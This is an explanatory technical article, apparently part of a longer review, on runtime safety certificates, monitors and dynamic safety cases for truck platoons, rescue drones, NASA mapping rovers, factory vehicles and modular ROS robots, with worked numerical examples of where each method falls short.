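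### From the hazard to the safety concept

The hazard in the study is that the actual distance is shorter than the safe distance. Reich and colleagues rate it ASIL D, the highest of the four integrity levels in ISO 26262, the safety standard for the electronics of road vehicles. The safety goal is that the platoon never violates the safe distance while driving.

To find the causes, the engineers next describe the platoon as a network of services, such as one that supplies the follower's speed and another that uses it to calculate the braking distance. They then build fault trees, diagrams that trace a failure back to the combinations of faults that could produce it. The dangerous errors are those that make the calculated distance too short and control errors that make the actual gap shorter than the calculated one.

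In the safety concept, the engineers counter each error by either assuming the worst possible value or monitoring the actual value during the drive.

| Dangerous error | Values to monitor | Values with a worst-case assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Follower's reaction distance too low | Follower's speed | Reaction time |
| Follower's acceleration distance too low | – | Reaction time, follower's acceleration |
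| Follower's braking distance too low | Follower's speed | Follower's acceleration and braking, reaction time |
| Leader's braking distance too high | Leader's speed | Leader's braking |
| Actual gap shorter than calculated | – | Control error |

A worst-case assumption needs a justification. For example, the engineers could argue from physics that no truck brakes harder than 9.81 metres per second squared. The assumption also makes the follower keep a longer gap, even though the leader rarely brakes hard. In the illustration, replacing the leader's braking figure of 7 with 9.81 lengthens the gap from 24 to 37 metres. *Engineering a sustainable world by enhancing the scope of systems of systems* (2024) describes a remedy in which the leader reports its own braking capability, so that the follower does not have to assume the best possible brakes.

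A monitor lets the follower plan for the worst case in the present situation instead of the worst case in all situations. But if the monitor is wrong, the gap may be too short. Reich and colleagues therefore require engineers to develop each monitor to the same integrity level as the hazard. For a speed monitor, this means redundant measurements and a separate argument that the remaining error stays within a stated bound.

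### Certificates with conditions

The engineers collect the safety argument, analyses and evidence in a Digital Dependability Identity (DDI). *WAP* (Schneider, Trapp and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a living assurance case that the manufacturer issues with a product and maintains throughout the product's life. It can omit design details the manufacturer wants to keep secret.

The version on board the truck contains only what the truck needs to evaluate changing conditions. Reich and colleagues express these conditions as Conditional Safety Certificates, or ConSerts. Each certificate contains three kinds of element:

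- A guarantee is a safety property that the vehicle provides if certain conditions hold.
- A demand is a property that the vehicle needs from its partner.
- Runtime evidence is the yes-or-no result of a check during operation, such as whether the radio delay is below a limit.

A Boolean formula connects the demands and the evidence to each guarantee. Before release, safety experts or an independent body review the argument that the guarantee follows from its conditions. While driving, the platoon only has to check whether those conditions hold.

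This saves work when products can be combined in many ways. Schneider and colleagues give the example of a baler that controls the speed and steering of the tractor pulling it. At the time, such products on the market worked only in fixed pairs that their manufacturers had analysed together. With one certificate per model, ten tractor models and ten baler models need only 20 certificates, rather than a joint analysis for each of the 100 possible pairs.

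The platoon study gives each truck three levels of guarantee. The table lists them with their conditions.

| Truck | Guarantee | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Leader | Reported speed is at most 2 km/h too high | Wheel-speed measurement and engine-based speed calculation both work |
| Leader | Reported speed is at most 4 km/h too high | Engine-based speed calculation works |
| Leader | No safe speed report | None |
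| Follower | High-quality platooning, with a small gap | Radio delay under 300 milliseconds, own speed measurement works, leader's report at most 2 km/h too high |
| Follower | Medium-quality platooning | The same, but the leader's report may be up to 4 km/h too high |
| Follower | No safe platooning | None |

The leader's certificate limits how far the leader can overstate its speed, because that is the dangerous error. If the leader reports 25 metres per second but drives 2 km/h slower, its stopping distance is about 2 metres shorter than the follower calculates. The follower must add this distance to the gap, or about 4 metres if the error can reach 4 km/h.

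*Overture*, an introduction to ConSerts from Fraunhofer IESE, the German institute where researchers developed much of the method, separates two stages of checking. In the first, when vehicles or machines form a group, software tests whether each guarantee concerns the same type of service as the matching demand and whether their ranges are compatible. A leader that guarantees a speed error of at most 2 km/h satisfies a demand for at most 4 km/h, but a guarantee of 4 km/h would not satisfy a demand for 2 km/h.

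After that, monitors repeatedly check whether the conditions currently hold, starting with the systems that don't depend on others. In the platoon, the leader first determines which speed guarantee it can give and sends the result to the follower, which combines it with its own evidence.

If the leader's stability control fails, for example, the wheel-speed measurement becomes unavailable. The leader can then guarantee only the 4 km/h bound, and the follower changes from high to medium quality. In the illustration, this increases the gap by about 2 metres, and the platoon can continue.

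### When the radio link slows down

A slow radio link adds far more to the required gap. Suppose the follower needs 0.1 seconds to process a message and apply the brakes. If the message takes 0.1 seconds to arrive, the reaction time is 0.2 seconds and the required gap, ignoring errors in the speed report, is 24 metres. But the certificate allows delays of up to 0.3 seconds, and at that limit the reaction time is 0.4 seconds and the required gap is 30 metres. The follower must therefore stay 30 metres back if its software checks only that the delay is below the limit, and can close to 24 metres only if the software puts the measured delay into the formula.

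Now heavy rain raises the delay to 900 milliseconds. The link monitor detects that the delay exceeds 300 milliseconds, and the runtime evidence changes from true to false. Both platooning guarantees depend on this evidence, so the only guarantee still valid is "no safe platooning", and the follower has to drop back and end the platoon.

The manufacturer could have prepared for this with another guarantee that allows a delay of up to 0.9 seconds at a gap of 48 metres. The trucks would then stay in a platoon but benefit less from the slipstream. Reviewers would have to approve this guarantee before release, because the trucks can only choose from guarantees that engineers have already justified.

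The trucks also need time to adjust their gap after the certificate changes. When the evidence becomes false, they are still 24 metres apart, half of what the formula now requires. If the follower brakes at 2 metres per second squared while the leader keeps its speed, the gap is sufficient again after just under 2 seconds, partly because the lower speed shortens the follower's stopping distance. If the leader brakes hard before then, the follower may not be able to stop in time. Engineers can cover this interval by adding a reserve to the gap or setting a warning threshold below 300 milliseconds.

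The monitor may add its own delay. The monitors that Fraunhofer IESE describes take a majority vote over the latest readings, so that a single bad reading doesn't break up the group. If the vote covers three readings and the monitor takes ten readings a second, the evidence becomes false only at the second bad reading, up to 0.2 seconds after the link slows down. Adding 0.2 seconds to the follower's reaction time lengthens the required gap by about 6 metres.

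Missing data is easier to handle. In the institute's example code, an unknown value counts as false, so the system withdraws the guarantee when a sensor supplies no reading. This may interrupt the platoon unnecessarily, but it keeps the system from treating a missing reading as safe.

The software that evaluates the certificates also needs to be verified. Fraunhofer IESE estimates that it takes about 150 lines of code, plus about 10 for each element of a certificate, which is short enough for reviewers to read. The institute could not yet verify the compiler that translates this code into an executable program.

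### What the trucks take on trust

Reviewers can establish before the drive that each guarantee follows from its conditions, and the monitors can check on the road whether those conditions appear to hold. The following truck still has to rely on some information that neither the reviewers nor the monitors confirm.

One example is the leader's declaration of its braking capability. If the leader declares 7 metres per second squared but can actually brake at 9, a gap of 24 metres is about 10 metres too short. In an emergency stop, the follower could hit the stationary leader at about 10 metres per second, or 36 km/h. Until then, the follower's software would have calculated that the gap was safe. The follower could compare the declaration with the leader's ordinary braking, but gentle braking does not show how hard a truck can brake.

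Declarations about sensors raise a similar problem. According to Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Sensor source matters*, the European standard that vehicles use to share what their sensors detect did not yet include information about the quality of the source. In the institute's project on connected driving, a car abandons its left turn if it receives low-reliability data about the intersection. This works only if the sender describes its source correctly.

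The leader's best guarantee requires two different ways of determining speed, but both can be wrong for the same reason. For example, a calculation from wheel speed and one from engine speed may both use a stored tyre size. If wear has reduced a tyre's radius from 500 to 485 millimetres, both overstate the speed by about 3 per cent, an error of about 2.7 km/h at a reported 90 km/h. The two results agree and both checks report "working", but the guarantee that the error is at most 2 km/h is false.

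The analysis leaves out other hazards. Reich and colleagues restrict their example to speed control in a platoon of two trucks. If a car cuts in between them, the follower can be too close to the car while still at a safe distance from the leader. The safety concept includes the claim that engineers have found all relevant failure modes, with the fault trees as evidence, but a fault tree for the distance between two trucks does not cover the car. The study works through the engineering from hazard to certificate but reports no measurements from trucks on the road.

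Kabir and Papadopoulos object in *Computational Intelligence for Safety Assurance of Cooperative Systems of Systems* that contracts written in advance suit only situations that engineers can foresee. Cars and traffic infrastructure can meet in endless configurations, and no single authority controls them all. The paper proposes software agents that use models of each system to reason about safety, and demonstrates the approach on a simulated production cell.

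In the cell, three robots have to drill a hole, insert a screw and tighten it, in that order. When a tool breaks, the model determines whether the present assignment still works, whether the robots can swap tasks, or whether production must stop. It gave the expected answers in the six reported hypothetical scenarios. Engineers did not have to prepare a certificate for each arrangement of the robots, but they did have to specify the eight possible states of each robot. The approach therefore lets a system handle more situations, but engineers still have to plan ahead.

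For the platoon, Reich and colleagues plan to add probabilities to the certificates to account for uncertain perception. Schneider and colleagues list incomplete observation and security among the open problems. Security matters because an attacker who falsifies a message could change which guarantee the follower treats as valid.

### Certificates for learned components

Uncertain perception matters more when the runtime evidence concerns a neural network. *Multi-Partner Project* (Nikolaou, Savva and colleagues, 2025) uses ConSerts in a group of three search-and-rescue drones. Each drone's certificate determines whether it can continue, hold its position, return to base or make an emergency landing. A decision component for the mission combines the results and can transfer tasks between drones.

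The certificates form a hierarchy. A drone's options depend on the reliability of its battery, motors and communication, and on how accurately it can navigate. Navigation can use GPS, the drone's camera or help from nearby drones, and each source has its own certificate. The certificate for camera-based navigation requires a working camera and a satisfactory result from SafeML, a monitor for learned components.

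SafeML compares the latest camera images with a reference set from the network's training data by calculating a statistical distance between the two sets. The larger the distance, the less confidence the drone places in the network. A threshold can turn the distance into the yes-or-no evidence that a ConSert needs. This evidence shows whether the images resemble the training data, but the network can still misinterpret an image that does.

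The researchers tested the system in simulations and in the field. In one scenario, a drone's battery charge suddenly fell from 80 to 40 per cent. Without the new software, the drone returned to base for a replacement. With it, the drone finished its mission, and availability rose from 80 to 91 per cent. The drone could keep flying until its estimated probability of failure reached 0.9, so this result shows better availability but not better safety.

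In another scenario, the monitors reported more than 90 per cent uncertainty about detecting people from high altitude. After the drone descended, the uncertainty fell to about 75 per cent, and the detection accuracy was 99.8 per cent. Nikolaou and colleagues give no accuracy for the higher altitude, so the size of the improvement is unknown. An uncertainty of 75 per cent alongside almost perfect accuracy indicates that this score, like the confidence score a network learns to output, is not a probability.

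In the third scenario, an attacker sent false messages to a drone. A security monitor detected the attack, and the certificates switched the drone to guidance from a neighbour, which helped it land safely without GPS. The neighbour locates the drone with a camera and a neural network. The drone's safety therefore depends on a learned component in another machine, much as the follower's safety depends on the leader's speed report.

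A single yes-or-no condition can also hide large differences in a network's performance. *CUBICS* (2026), which uses a related type of contract, instead gives a separate probability for each combination of factors such as weather and time of day. In a test on road images, a detector found 65 per cent of 24,650 people overall, but only 5 of 22 in fog at dawn or dusk. The overall figure would satisfy a certificate that required the detector to find at least 60 per cent of people, even though the detector would fall far short of that in such fog. With only 22 cases, the true rate in such fog is very uncertain, and the method records this uncertainty along with the estimate.

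The vehicle then has to recognise which conditions it is in. Suppose engineers mistakenly added 22 sightings from clear days to the 22 from fog, and the detector had found about 14 of the added people. The apparent success rate in fog would rise from 23 to 43 per cent, although the detector had not changed. *CUBICS* tests this kind of error and finds that it has the greatest effect where data are scarce. The method could in principle pass one component's probabilities to the next, as the leader passes its speed guarantee to the follower, but so far it has been evaluated only on individual components.

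## NASA's mapping rovers and a safety case updated from telemetry

The trucks in a platoon rely on guarantees fixed before the drive, so a wrong figure in the safety argument stays wrong. In Troupe, a project at NASA's Ames Research Center, a fleet of rovers maps unknown terrain together. The project is a step towards a safety case whose figures change with experience. Monitors on each rover produce measurements, which the rover sends to a ground station, where engineers can compare them with the estimates in the safety case.

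*Dynamic Assurance of Autonomous Systems through Ground Control Software* (Sljivo, Mavridou and colleagues, 2024) traces one hazard, an error in a rover's estimate of its own position. LOCIO, a program on the rover, determines the position from radio signals. The navigation software and the software that builds a map from camera images both use the result. If the position is wrong, the rover may hit an obstacle or stand still while it waits for a better estimate. The rovers also share their maps, so one rover's error can put a rock in the wrong place on another rover's map.

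### From a hazard to a requirement

The engineers start with a bow-tie diagram, which has the hazardous event in the centre, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. Controls are marked on the lines between them. These are measures that stop a cause from leading to the event or the event from leading to harm. The diagram also shows what could weaken each control.

The main control against a wrong position is a Kalman filter. It predicts the next position from the rover's motion, then moves that prediction part of the way towards the new reading. This smooths out small errors, but a very wrong reading still distorts the estimate. For example, if a rover at the 10-metre mark moves at 0.5 metres per second, the filter predicts 10.5 metres one second later. If the reading is 14 metres and the filter corrects by 30 per cent of the difference, the estimate becomes 11.55 metres,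 which is more than a metre off.

Sljivo and colleagues observed two kinds of large error. Some readings fall outside fixed limits, so a simple threshold can detect them. Others look plausible on their own, and software can detect them only by checking the rover's speed, heading or pattern of movement. For example, the rover is too slow to move from 10 to 14 metres within a second, so that jump must be an error even if the 14-metre mark is inside the area. A separate control handles each kind, and the design estimate was that each would catch 99 per cent of the large errors before they reached the filter.

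The two controls handle different errors, so the second is not a backup for the first. If 800 of 1,000 large errors are outside the limits and 200 are impossible jumps, and each control catches 99 per cent of its own kind, 10 errors reach the filter. If the second control catches only 90 per cent, 28 do. Neither control is designed for slow drift. A reading that drifts by 5 centimetres per second is 3 metres off after a minute without having left the limits or jumped. In the formula for monitors with partial coverage, drift reduces the scope *c*, so a higher success rate *s* does not help.

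The engineers calculate the remaining risk of a collision from estimates like the 99 per cent, so they need to know whether these estimates hold in operation. To check this, they define assurance measures, such as the number of position errors detected, the number of times a wrong position degraded the rover's performance, and the trend of the error over the last few seconds.

They also write requirements for the controls:

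- A runtime monitor raises a flag when it detects an invalid change of location.
- LOCIO also checks for impossible changes and raises a flag.
- LOCIO discards readings outside the limits before it publishes a position.
- A runtime monitor raises a flag if the quality of the position signal stays critical for more than one second.
- The average position includes only readings without an invalid-location flag.

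### From a requirement to a running monitor

Six tools take the engineers from the diagram to the display on the ground.

| Tool | Purpose |
|---|---|
| AdvoCATE | Stores the hazards, bow-tie diagrams and safety argument |
| FRET | Translates requirements in restricted English into formulas |
| Copilot | Compiles the specification of a monitor into C code |
| Ogma | Wraps this code in an application for the rover |
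| R2U2 | Checks formulas on board against messages from the rover's other programs |
| OpenC3 Cosmos | Displays telemetry at the ground station and sends commands |

A sentence in FRET has up to six fields, including a condition, the responsible component, a time limit and a required response. The requirement about signal quality becomes "whenever pos_qf_critical LOCIO shall within 1 seconds satisfy pos_qf_low". FRET translates such a sentence into temporal logic, a notation for statements about what is true at different times. In a common form of this notation, the requirement is

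G(critical → F[0,1] low).

G means "at every moment", and F[0,1] means "at some moment within the next second". When the quality becomes critical, a monitor's verdict may therefore stay "unknown" for up to a second. FRET also produces a version that refers only to the past, which a monitor can evaluate from readings it already has.

Engineers can test their wording in FRET's simulator by changing the signals over time and checking whether the requirement holds. This can reveal cases they did not consider, such as the quality jumping from critical straight to good. If "low" is true only while the quality is in the low band, the formula counts this improvement as a violation.

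Copilot's code runs in predictable time and within a fixed memory limit, which suits a small onboard computer. A verifier that comes with the compiler proves that the C code matches the specification. To build the monitoring application, Ogma needs a list of the data to monitor and a database that links the name of each data item to the message carrying it. The application receives those messages, re-evaluates the monitors whenever new data arrive, and publishes the results to be sent to the ground. Ogma can also generate monitors for the Robot Operating System, a widely used framework for robot software.

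R2U2 runs as a separate program, so engineers do not have to modify the rover's control software. On Troupe, it runs once a second to keep its computing load small. A rover moving at 0.5 metres per second can therefore travel half a metre before R2U2 evaluates a new error. R2U2's formulas can cover the software, the sensors or the rover's behaviour. For instance, a formula can check that the rover has a positive speed soon after a command to drive forward. If it does not, the motor current can help distinguish a motor fault from wheels spinning in dust.

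The proof for Copilot shows that the code matches the specification, but it does not show that the specification expresses what the engineers meant. A small slip in a specification can reverse its meaning. Sljivo and colleagues describe one R2U2 signal as "have not speeded in the last 5 seconds", but the formula they print for it is true when the rover *has* exceeded the speed threshold at least once in that time. This may only be a misprint, but if the same slip were in a specification, a proof that the code matches that specification would still succeed.

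### One rover on a table

The experiment used one rover with both kinds of monitor. The rover stood still on a table for 60 seconds, then someone moved it around on the table for 30 seconds. Between seconds 90 and 110, it left the table and returned. At about 130 seconds, someone moved it away quickly, and at 150 seconds it was back on the table, where it stayed until the end.

The Copilot monitor counted violations of the requirement about invalid changes of location, which coincided with unreasonable estimates of position and speed along one axis. R2U2 reported whether the rover was stationary, whether it was moving too fast and whether it was on the table. It classified the rover as stationary when the formula H[0,5](speed < θ) was true, meaning that the speed had stayed below the threshold θ for the last five seconds. This filtered out short false alarms. An average position from the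 radio system had a similar effect, but it was affected by the signal dropouts that the Copilot monitor reported.

Except during start-up, signal quality never became low or critical, though it sometimes fell below 70 per cent, the threshold for optimal quality, while someone was moving the rover. The signal quality requirement therefore held while the other monitor was counting impossible positions. With only the quality monitor, the ground station would have received a false all-clear about the rover's position.

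The Cosmos screens displayed several of these signals live during another run. The experiment showed that the chain of tools works from the written requirement to the display. Sljivo and colleagues compared the monitors' output with how people had moved the rover rather than with a precise record of its true position, so the experiment did not measure a catch rate for either control, and the 99 per cent remained a design estimate.

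### What it takes to support 99 per cent

Testers could check the estimate by collecting large position errors and counting how many the control catches. Suppose it catches all *n* of them. If its true catch rate were only 99 per cent, the probability of this result would be 0.99ⁿ. To claim at least 99 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, the testers need this probability to be no more than 5 per cent:

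0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1.

The testers therefore need the control to catch 299 errors without a miss. If it misses one, they need 473 errors in total to support the same claim. Troupe has two controls, each for a different kind of error, so the testers need 299 errors of each kind, or 598 in all.

A control that only just meets its target will probably fail this test. If its true catch rate is exactly 99 per cent, it has a 5 per cent chance of catching 299 errors in a row, compared with 74 per cent if the rate is 99.9 per cent. The developer therefore needs a control considerably better than claimed, or a much larger sample.

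The errors also have to be independent of one another. If a metal cabinet blocks the radio signal for 30 seconds and LOCIO receives one bad reading per second, all 30 errors have the same cause. A control that recognises the first bad reading will probably recognise the others too, so counting all 30 would make the evidence seem stronger than it is.

The monitor's own log cannot supply the 299 errors, however long the rover drives, because it records only the errors the monitor catches. If 1,000 large errors occur, the log will contain 990 of them if the monitor catches 990, and 700 if it catches only 700. The catch rate calculated from the log is 100 per cent in both cases. An operator might even take the shorter log as a sign that the positioning system had improved.

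The testers need another way to find errors. In a test hall, they could track the rover with ceiling cameras and compare the position the cameras measure with LOCIO's. They could also feed false readings into the software, which could produce 299 errors in an afternoon, but only of the types the testers thought of.

The second source does not have to find every error. If the cameras cover part of the hall and reveal 50 large errors, 40 of which are in the monitor's log, the estimated catch rate is 80 per cent. This is a fair estimate if the errors in view of the cameras are typical of the rest. If the radio signal is worst behind the shelves, where the cameras have no view, the estimate will be too high.

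### Dynamic safety cases

The dynamic assurance case, which Troupe has in common with *ACCESS*, grew out of work on "through-life" safety, which aims to keep the argument valid for as long as a system is in use. Denney, Pai and Habli introduced the term "dynamic safety cases" in 2015, according to Jaradat and Punnekkat, in *Using Safety Contracts to Verify Design Assumptions During Runtime*. Their reason was that a developer's confidence before release may turn out to be too high or too low, which leaves flaws in the reasoning about safety. They proposed a cycle of four activities:

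- identify the sources of uncertainty in the safety case
- monitor the system and its surroundings for data about them
- analyse whether the data stay within set thresholds, and update the confidence in the claims
- respond, with some actions planned in advance and some automated.

Denney and Pai also worked on AdvoCATE, the tool that holds Troupe's safety case. In the 2024 study, the measurements reach the screens at the ground station but do not flow back into AdvoCATE. If the count of position errors rises, an engineer has to notice, find the claims that depend on it and revise them. Sljivo and colleagues left it to future work to connect the two programs and to determine which other points in the argument could use the measurements.

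### Assumed and observed failure rates

Jaradat and Punnekkat describe how measurements could be linked back to particular claims. Their example is an automated guided vehicle that carries materials through a factory where people also work. The hazard is that the vehicle stops detecting obstacles while it is moving. The vehicle has two lidar sensors, a control system and two batteries. Before release, engineers take the failure rate of each part from a handbook or the manufacturer and combine the rates in a fault tree. The safety case then relies on the assumption that the parts will fail no more often in the factory than these rates imply.

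The fault tree gives a probability of 7.36 × 10⁻⁸ for losing obstacle detection. The limit is 10⁻⁷, which leaves a margin of 2.64 × 10⁻⁸ for parts that perform worse than assumed. The control system contributes 3.5 × 10⁻⁹ to the total. If every other part performs as assumed, its contribution can rise to 2.99 × 10⁻⁸ before the total reaches the limit. Dividing that by the 8,760 hours in a year gives a maximum of 3.41 × 10⁻¹² failures per hour. The table lists the maximum failure rate for three parts.

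| Part | Assumed failures per hour | Maximum | Maximum divided by assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiring from battery to control system | 5 × 10⁻¹² | 8.02 × 10⁻¹² | 1.6 |
| Control system | 4 × 10⁻¹³ | 3.41 × 10⁻¹² | 8.5 |
| One lidar sensor | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.63 × 10⁻⁶ | about 8,100 |

A lidar sensor can be thousands of times worse than assumed and still be acceptable, because the vehicle has a second one. The wiring has the smallest margin. Monitoring every part is impractical, so engineers rank the parts by their effect on safety and then adjust the ranking using their judgement. In the example, they put the control system first.

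For each part they monitor, the engineers write a safety contract that contains the assumed rate of dangerous failures, the maximum rate, and references to the fault tree and the GSN diagram. During operation, software calculates the observed rate by dividing the number of dangerous failures by the hours of use. If this rate reaches the maximum, the software marks the contract as broken, and the engineers follow the references to the claims they have to reconsider. They might then replace the part with a more reliable one or add a spare.

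But each maximum assumes that the other parts perform as expected. If the control system fails at a rate of 3.3 × 10⁻¹² and the wiring at 7.9 × 10⁻¹², both are below their maximum, so neither contract is broken. Together with the remaining parts, however, they bring the total to about 1.24 × 10⁻⁷, which is above the limit. As with the two warehouse robots, the system fails to meet its requirement even though each part meets its own. The engineers could avoid this by recalculating the whole fault tree with all the observed rates at once.

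The rates are also too small to confirm by observation. A fleet of 1,000 vehicles running day and night accumulates 8.76 million hours a year. To show with 90 per cent confidence that the control system's failure rate is below 3.41 × 10⁻¹² per hour, the fleet would have to run for about 77,000 years without a failure. However, a single failure in the first year could refute the assumption, because the observed rate would be about 33,000 times the maximum.

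Part of this difficulty comes from mismatched units. The limit of 10⁻⁷ is from IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, and applies to one hour of operation. The figure of 7.36 × 10⁻⁸ is the probability for a whole year. With a limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour, the same fleet could support the claim after about 2.6 years without a failure.

Jaradat and Punnekkat worked out the method on paper and did not apply it to factory data. Their software reads a log of the failures that the vehicle's diagnostics detect, but people have to enter undetected failures by hand, for example after an inspection. These are more dangerous because the vehicle keeps driving as if its protection still worked. If nobody inspects the vehicles, the count of undetected failures stays at zero and the contract remains intact.

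### Failure rates for each situation

A failure rate for a whole fleet can also hide the conditions in which failures occur. *CUBICS*, published in August 2026, keeps separate estimates for conditions such as fog at dawn and is intended for operational data. One way to collect such data is shadow mode, in which a learned component processes real sensor data without influencing the vehicle.

The difference matters for the 299 position errors. Suppose 280 of them occurred on open ground and 19 beside metal walls, which reflect radio signals, and the control caught them all. The pooled result supports a catch rate of 99 per cent for this mix of situations, but the 19 successes beside walls support a rate of only about 85 per cent there at the same confidence level. The evidence is therefore much weaker for a rover that spends the next month beside walls.

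*CUBICS* calculates the expected success rate from *r* successes and *s* failures as (*r* + 1) / (*r* + *s* + 2), unless engineers have a reason to start from a different assumption. The road images included only one truck in fog at night, and the detector missed it. The raw success rate is zero, but the formula gives 0.33, with an uncertainty of 0.67, which indicates that engineers should collect more data. The choice of starting assumption moves the estimate between 0.22 and 0.28 for the 22 people in fog at dawn or dusk, but has almost no effect for the 4,242 people on clear days.

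The method can combine the estimates into one figure, weighting each by how often its situation occurs. For detecting people, this gives the same success rate as pooling all the data, about 65 per cent, but the uncertainty is 21 times greater. The extra uncertainty comes from situations with little data and from not knowing exactly how often each situation will occur.

A vehicle often cannot be sure which situation it is in, so *CUBICS* divides each observation among the possible situations according to their probability. If the vehicle considers clear weather 80 per cent likely and fog 20 per cent likely, a missed pedestrian adds 0.8 failures to the record for clear weather and 0.2 to the record for fog. This is reasonable for a single observation, but it makes the records too similar. Suppose a detector finds 65 per cent of people in clear weather and 25 per cent in fog, the two conditions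 are equally common, and the vehicle always assigns 80 per cent probability to the correct condition. The records then settle at detection rates of 57 and 33 per cent. Collecting more data does not correct this, because every new observation is divided in the same way.

The researchers simulated 5,000 cycles, with eight combinations of rain, wind and time of day, to test whether the method recovers known failure rates. The estimates started almost completely uncertain and approached the true rates, but remained more uncertain for rare situations. However, the software always had access to the true situation, so the simulation did not test the division of observations.

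Another problem is that the method gives every observation the same weight, however old it is. If a component fails 100 times in its first 10,000 uses and then 100 times in the next 1,000, the calculated failure rate is 1.8 per cent, although the current rate is 10 per cent. The researchers plan to give older data less weight. They also point out that the number of situations multiplies with each factor. Ten factors with two values each produce 1,024 situations, and at 299 errors per situation, a claim of 99 per cent for each would need more than 300,000 errors.

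As with the traffic cones, counting misses requires correct answers to compare against. People had labelled every pedestrian in the road images, but a vehicle in shadow mode has no such labels.

### From one rover to a fleet

The experiment on the table did not involve cooperation between rovers, and it seems that no one has since tested these monitors on the whole fleet. Hejase, Katis and Mavridou's *Design, Formalization, and Verification of Decision Making for Intelligent Systems* describes a planned fleet of 4 to 10 rovers. In the first stage, each rover maps its own zone while staying in contact with the others. In the second, the rovers form a line to reach areas beyond the base station's radio range and pass their data back along the line.

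Hejase and colleagues check the software that decides what a rover does next, such as driving to its zone, mapping it or acting as a relay. They write the requirements in FRET, and another program either proves that a model of the software meets them or produces a sequence of events that violates them. The check runs before the rover does and covers more situations than a monitor will ever observe. But the model takes the rover's measurements as inputs, so a rover that measures its position wrongly can start mapping the neighbouring zone even though every decision follows the proven rules.

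The second stage also makes telemetry harder to interpret. When a rover is out of range, its measurements must pass through other rovers and may arrive late or not at all. If the position error count displayed on the ground has stayed at three for an hour, there may have been no new errors, or no new messages may have arrived. The display would need to show the time of the last message beside the count, and the safety case would need to limit how old the data may be.

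Local monitors on the rovers would not detect every problem either. If one rover's position estimate drifts by a metre, the rocks it adds to the shared map are a metre out of place. A second rover with a perfect position estimate can then drive into one of those rocks while its position monitor reports "not violated".

In *Swarm Mentality*, another group at NASA Ames (Kempa, Cramer and Frank, 2022) writes a requirement of this kind for four spacecraft as a whole and automatically derives an R2U2 monitor for each one. The spacecraft study the upper atmosphere using signals from GPS satellites, and whenever any of them can receive a signal, at least one should be monitoring it. Each monitor combines its own spacecraft's data with reports from the others and allows five time steps for messages to arrive, so that a short delay does not cause an alarm. For 32 GPS satellites, the formula needs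 576 operations, few enough to evaluate in real time.

In a simulation with real GPS data, the rovers covered 93 per cent of the visible signals on average but met the full requirement only 82 per cent of the time. Kempa and colleagues had set the software to balance coverage against observing interesting features, so a violation could be a deliberate choice rather than a fault. It could also result from missing data, and an operator would still have to find out the cause of each one.

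Their notation also lets a monitor check members of the group against one another. If one spacecraft reports that it is illuminating a target and enough of the others disagree, the monitor can treat the report as faulty. Rovers could similarly check their positions by measuring their distances to one another. These measurements could provide part of the second source needed for a catch rate, but a displaced radio beacon that all the rovers use would make all their position estimates wrong.

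Kempa and colleagues acknowledge that missing information remains a weakness of this approach. By default, a monitor uses the last value it received from another spacecraft. If that spacecraft reported that it was monitoring a GPS signal and then failed, the others would still count the signal as covered. An expiry time on messages can prevent this, and the spacecraft's changing positions would usually expose old data before long. Adams, Smith and colleagues (2026) note in *Multi-Agent Swarm State of the Art Report* that very few groups of spacecraft that make decisions together have flown, so experience from real missions is limited.

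## Modular robots with a contract and a monitor for each module

A single robot can also be a distributed system. Many robots run separate programs to estimate their position, plan routes, interpret camera images and control the wheels, sometimes on several processors. Developers often connect these modules with the Robot Operating System (ROS), one of the frameworks for which Ogma generates monitors. Modules can join or leave while the robot is running, and many use machine learning. Perez, Mavridou and colleagues (2022) write in *Monitoring ROS2* that both features make ROS robots difficult to verify formally.

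Modules exchange most of their data through topics, which are named channels. One module publishes messages on a topic, and every module subscribed to it receives them. A module can also call a service by sending a request to another module and waiting for the reply. For longer tasks, such as driving to a destination, ROS has actions, which provide progress reports and a final result.

No single verification method suits all these modules. Testers can test a neural network on sample images, while a short conventional program may allow a mathematical proof. The safety case must then combine the results for separate modules into a claim about the whole robot. For this purpose, *A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) gives each module a contract.

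### What a contract promises

An assume-guarantee contract states what a module assumes about its inputs and what it guarantees about its outputs. If *A* is the assumption, *G* the guarantee, *i* the input and *o* the output, the contract has the form

*A*(*i*) ⇒ ◇*G*(*o*), for all *i* and *o*.

The arrow means "if … then" and the diamond means "eventually". The guarantee does not cover inputs that violate the assumption, and it sets no deadline. The trucks' ConSerts also link guarantees to conditions, but the trucks re-evaluate them while driving. Engineers combine the modules' contracts before the robot runs.

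The main example is a rover in a simulated nuclear waste store. It has to measure the radiation at 12 waypoints and return to the entrance if the level is too high. The engineers first simplify the diagram of the rover's programs by hand. They leave out programs that have proved reliable elsewhere and merge related ones, which leaves four modules.

| Module | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
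| Localisation | None | It outputs exactly one estimated position |
| Navigation | There is exactly one estimated position | It reports arrival if, and only if, the estimated position matches the commanded destination |
| Radiation sensor | The reading is not negative | On a command to inspect, it marks the waypoint as inspected and classifies the reading as green (below 120), orange (from 120) or red (from 250) |
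| Agent | The radiation status is green, orange or red | It inspects each new waypoint, moves on if the status is green, and returns to the entrance if the status is orange or red or no waypoints remain |

The agent is the program that makes the rover's high-level decisions. None of the four modules is a learned component, but an image classifier could have a contract of the same form, with tests as its evidence.

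### From contracts to a claim about the rover

Luckcuck and colleagues combine contracts with a small set of inference rules. The simplest applies to modules in a row. If the first module's guarantee implies the second module's assumption, the two contracts combine into one:

*A*₁ ⇒ ◇*G*₁, *G*₁ ⇒ *A*₂ and *A*₂ ⇒ ◇*G*₂ together give *A*₁ ⇒ ◇*G*₂.

A second rule covers a module that sends output to several others, and a third covers a module that receives input from several others. A rule for loops follows from these three.

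The rover's agent receives input from navigation and the radiation sensor, so the engineers use the third rule. They have to show that the guarantees of these two modules together imply the agent's assumption. The agent assumes only that the radiation status is one of three colours, and the sensor module cannot output anything else. The rule then gives the system-level property

(exactly one estimated position) ∧ (radiation reading ≥ 0) ⇒ ◇*G*(agent).

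Localisation guarantees the first condition, so only the second depends on the environment. For example, if the reading at waypoint 7 is 260, the sensor module outputs "red" and the agent eventually commands a return to the entrance.

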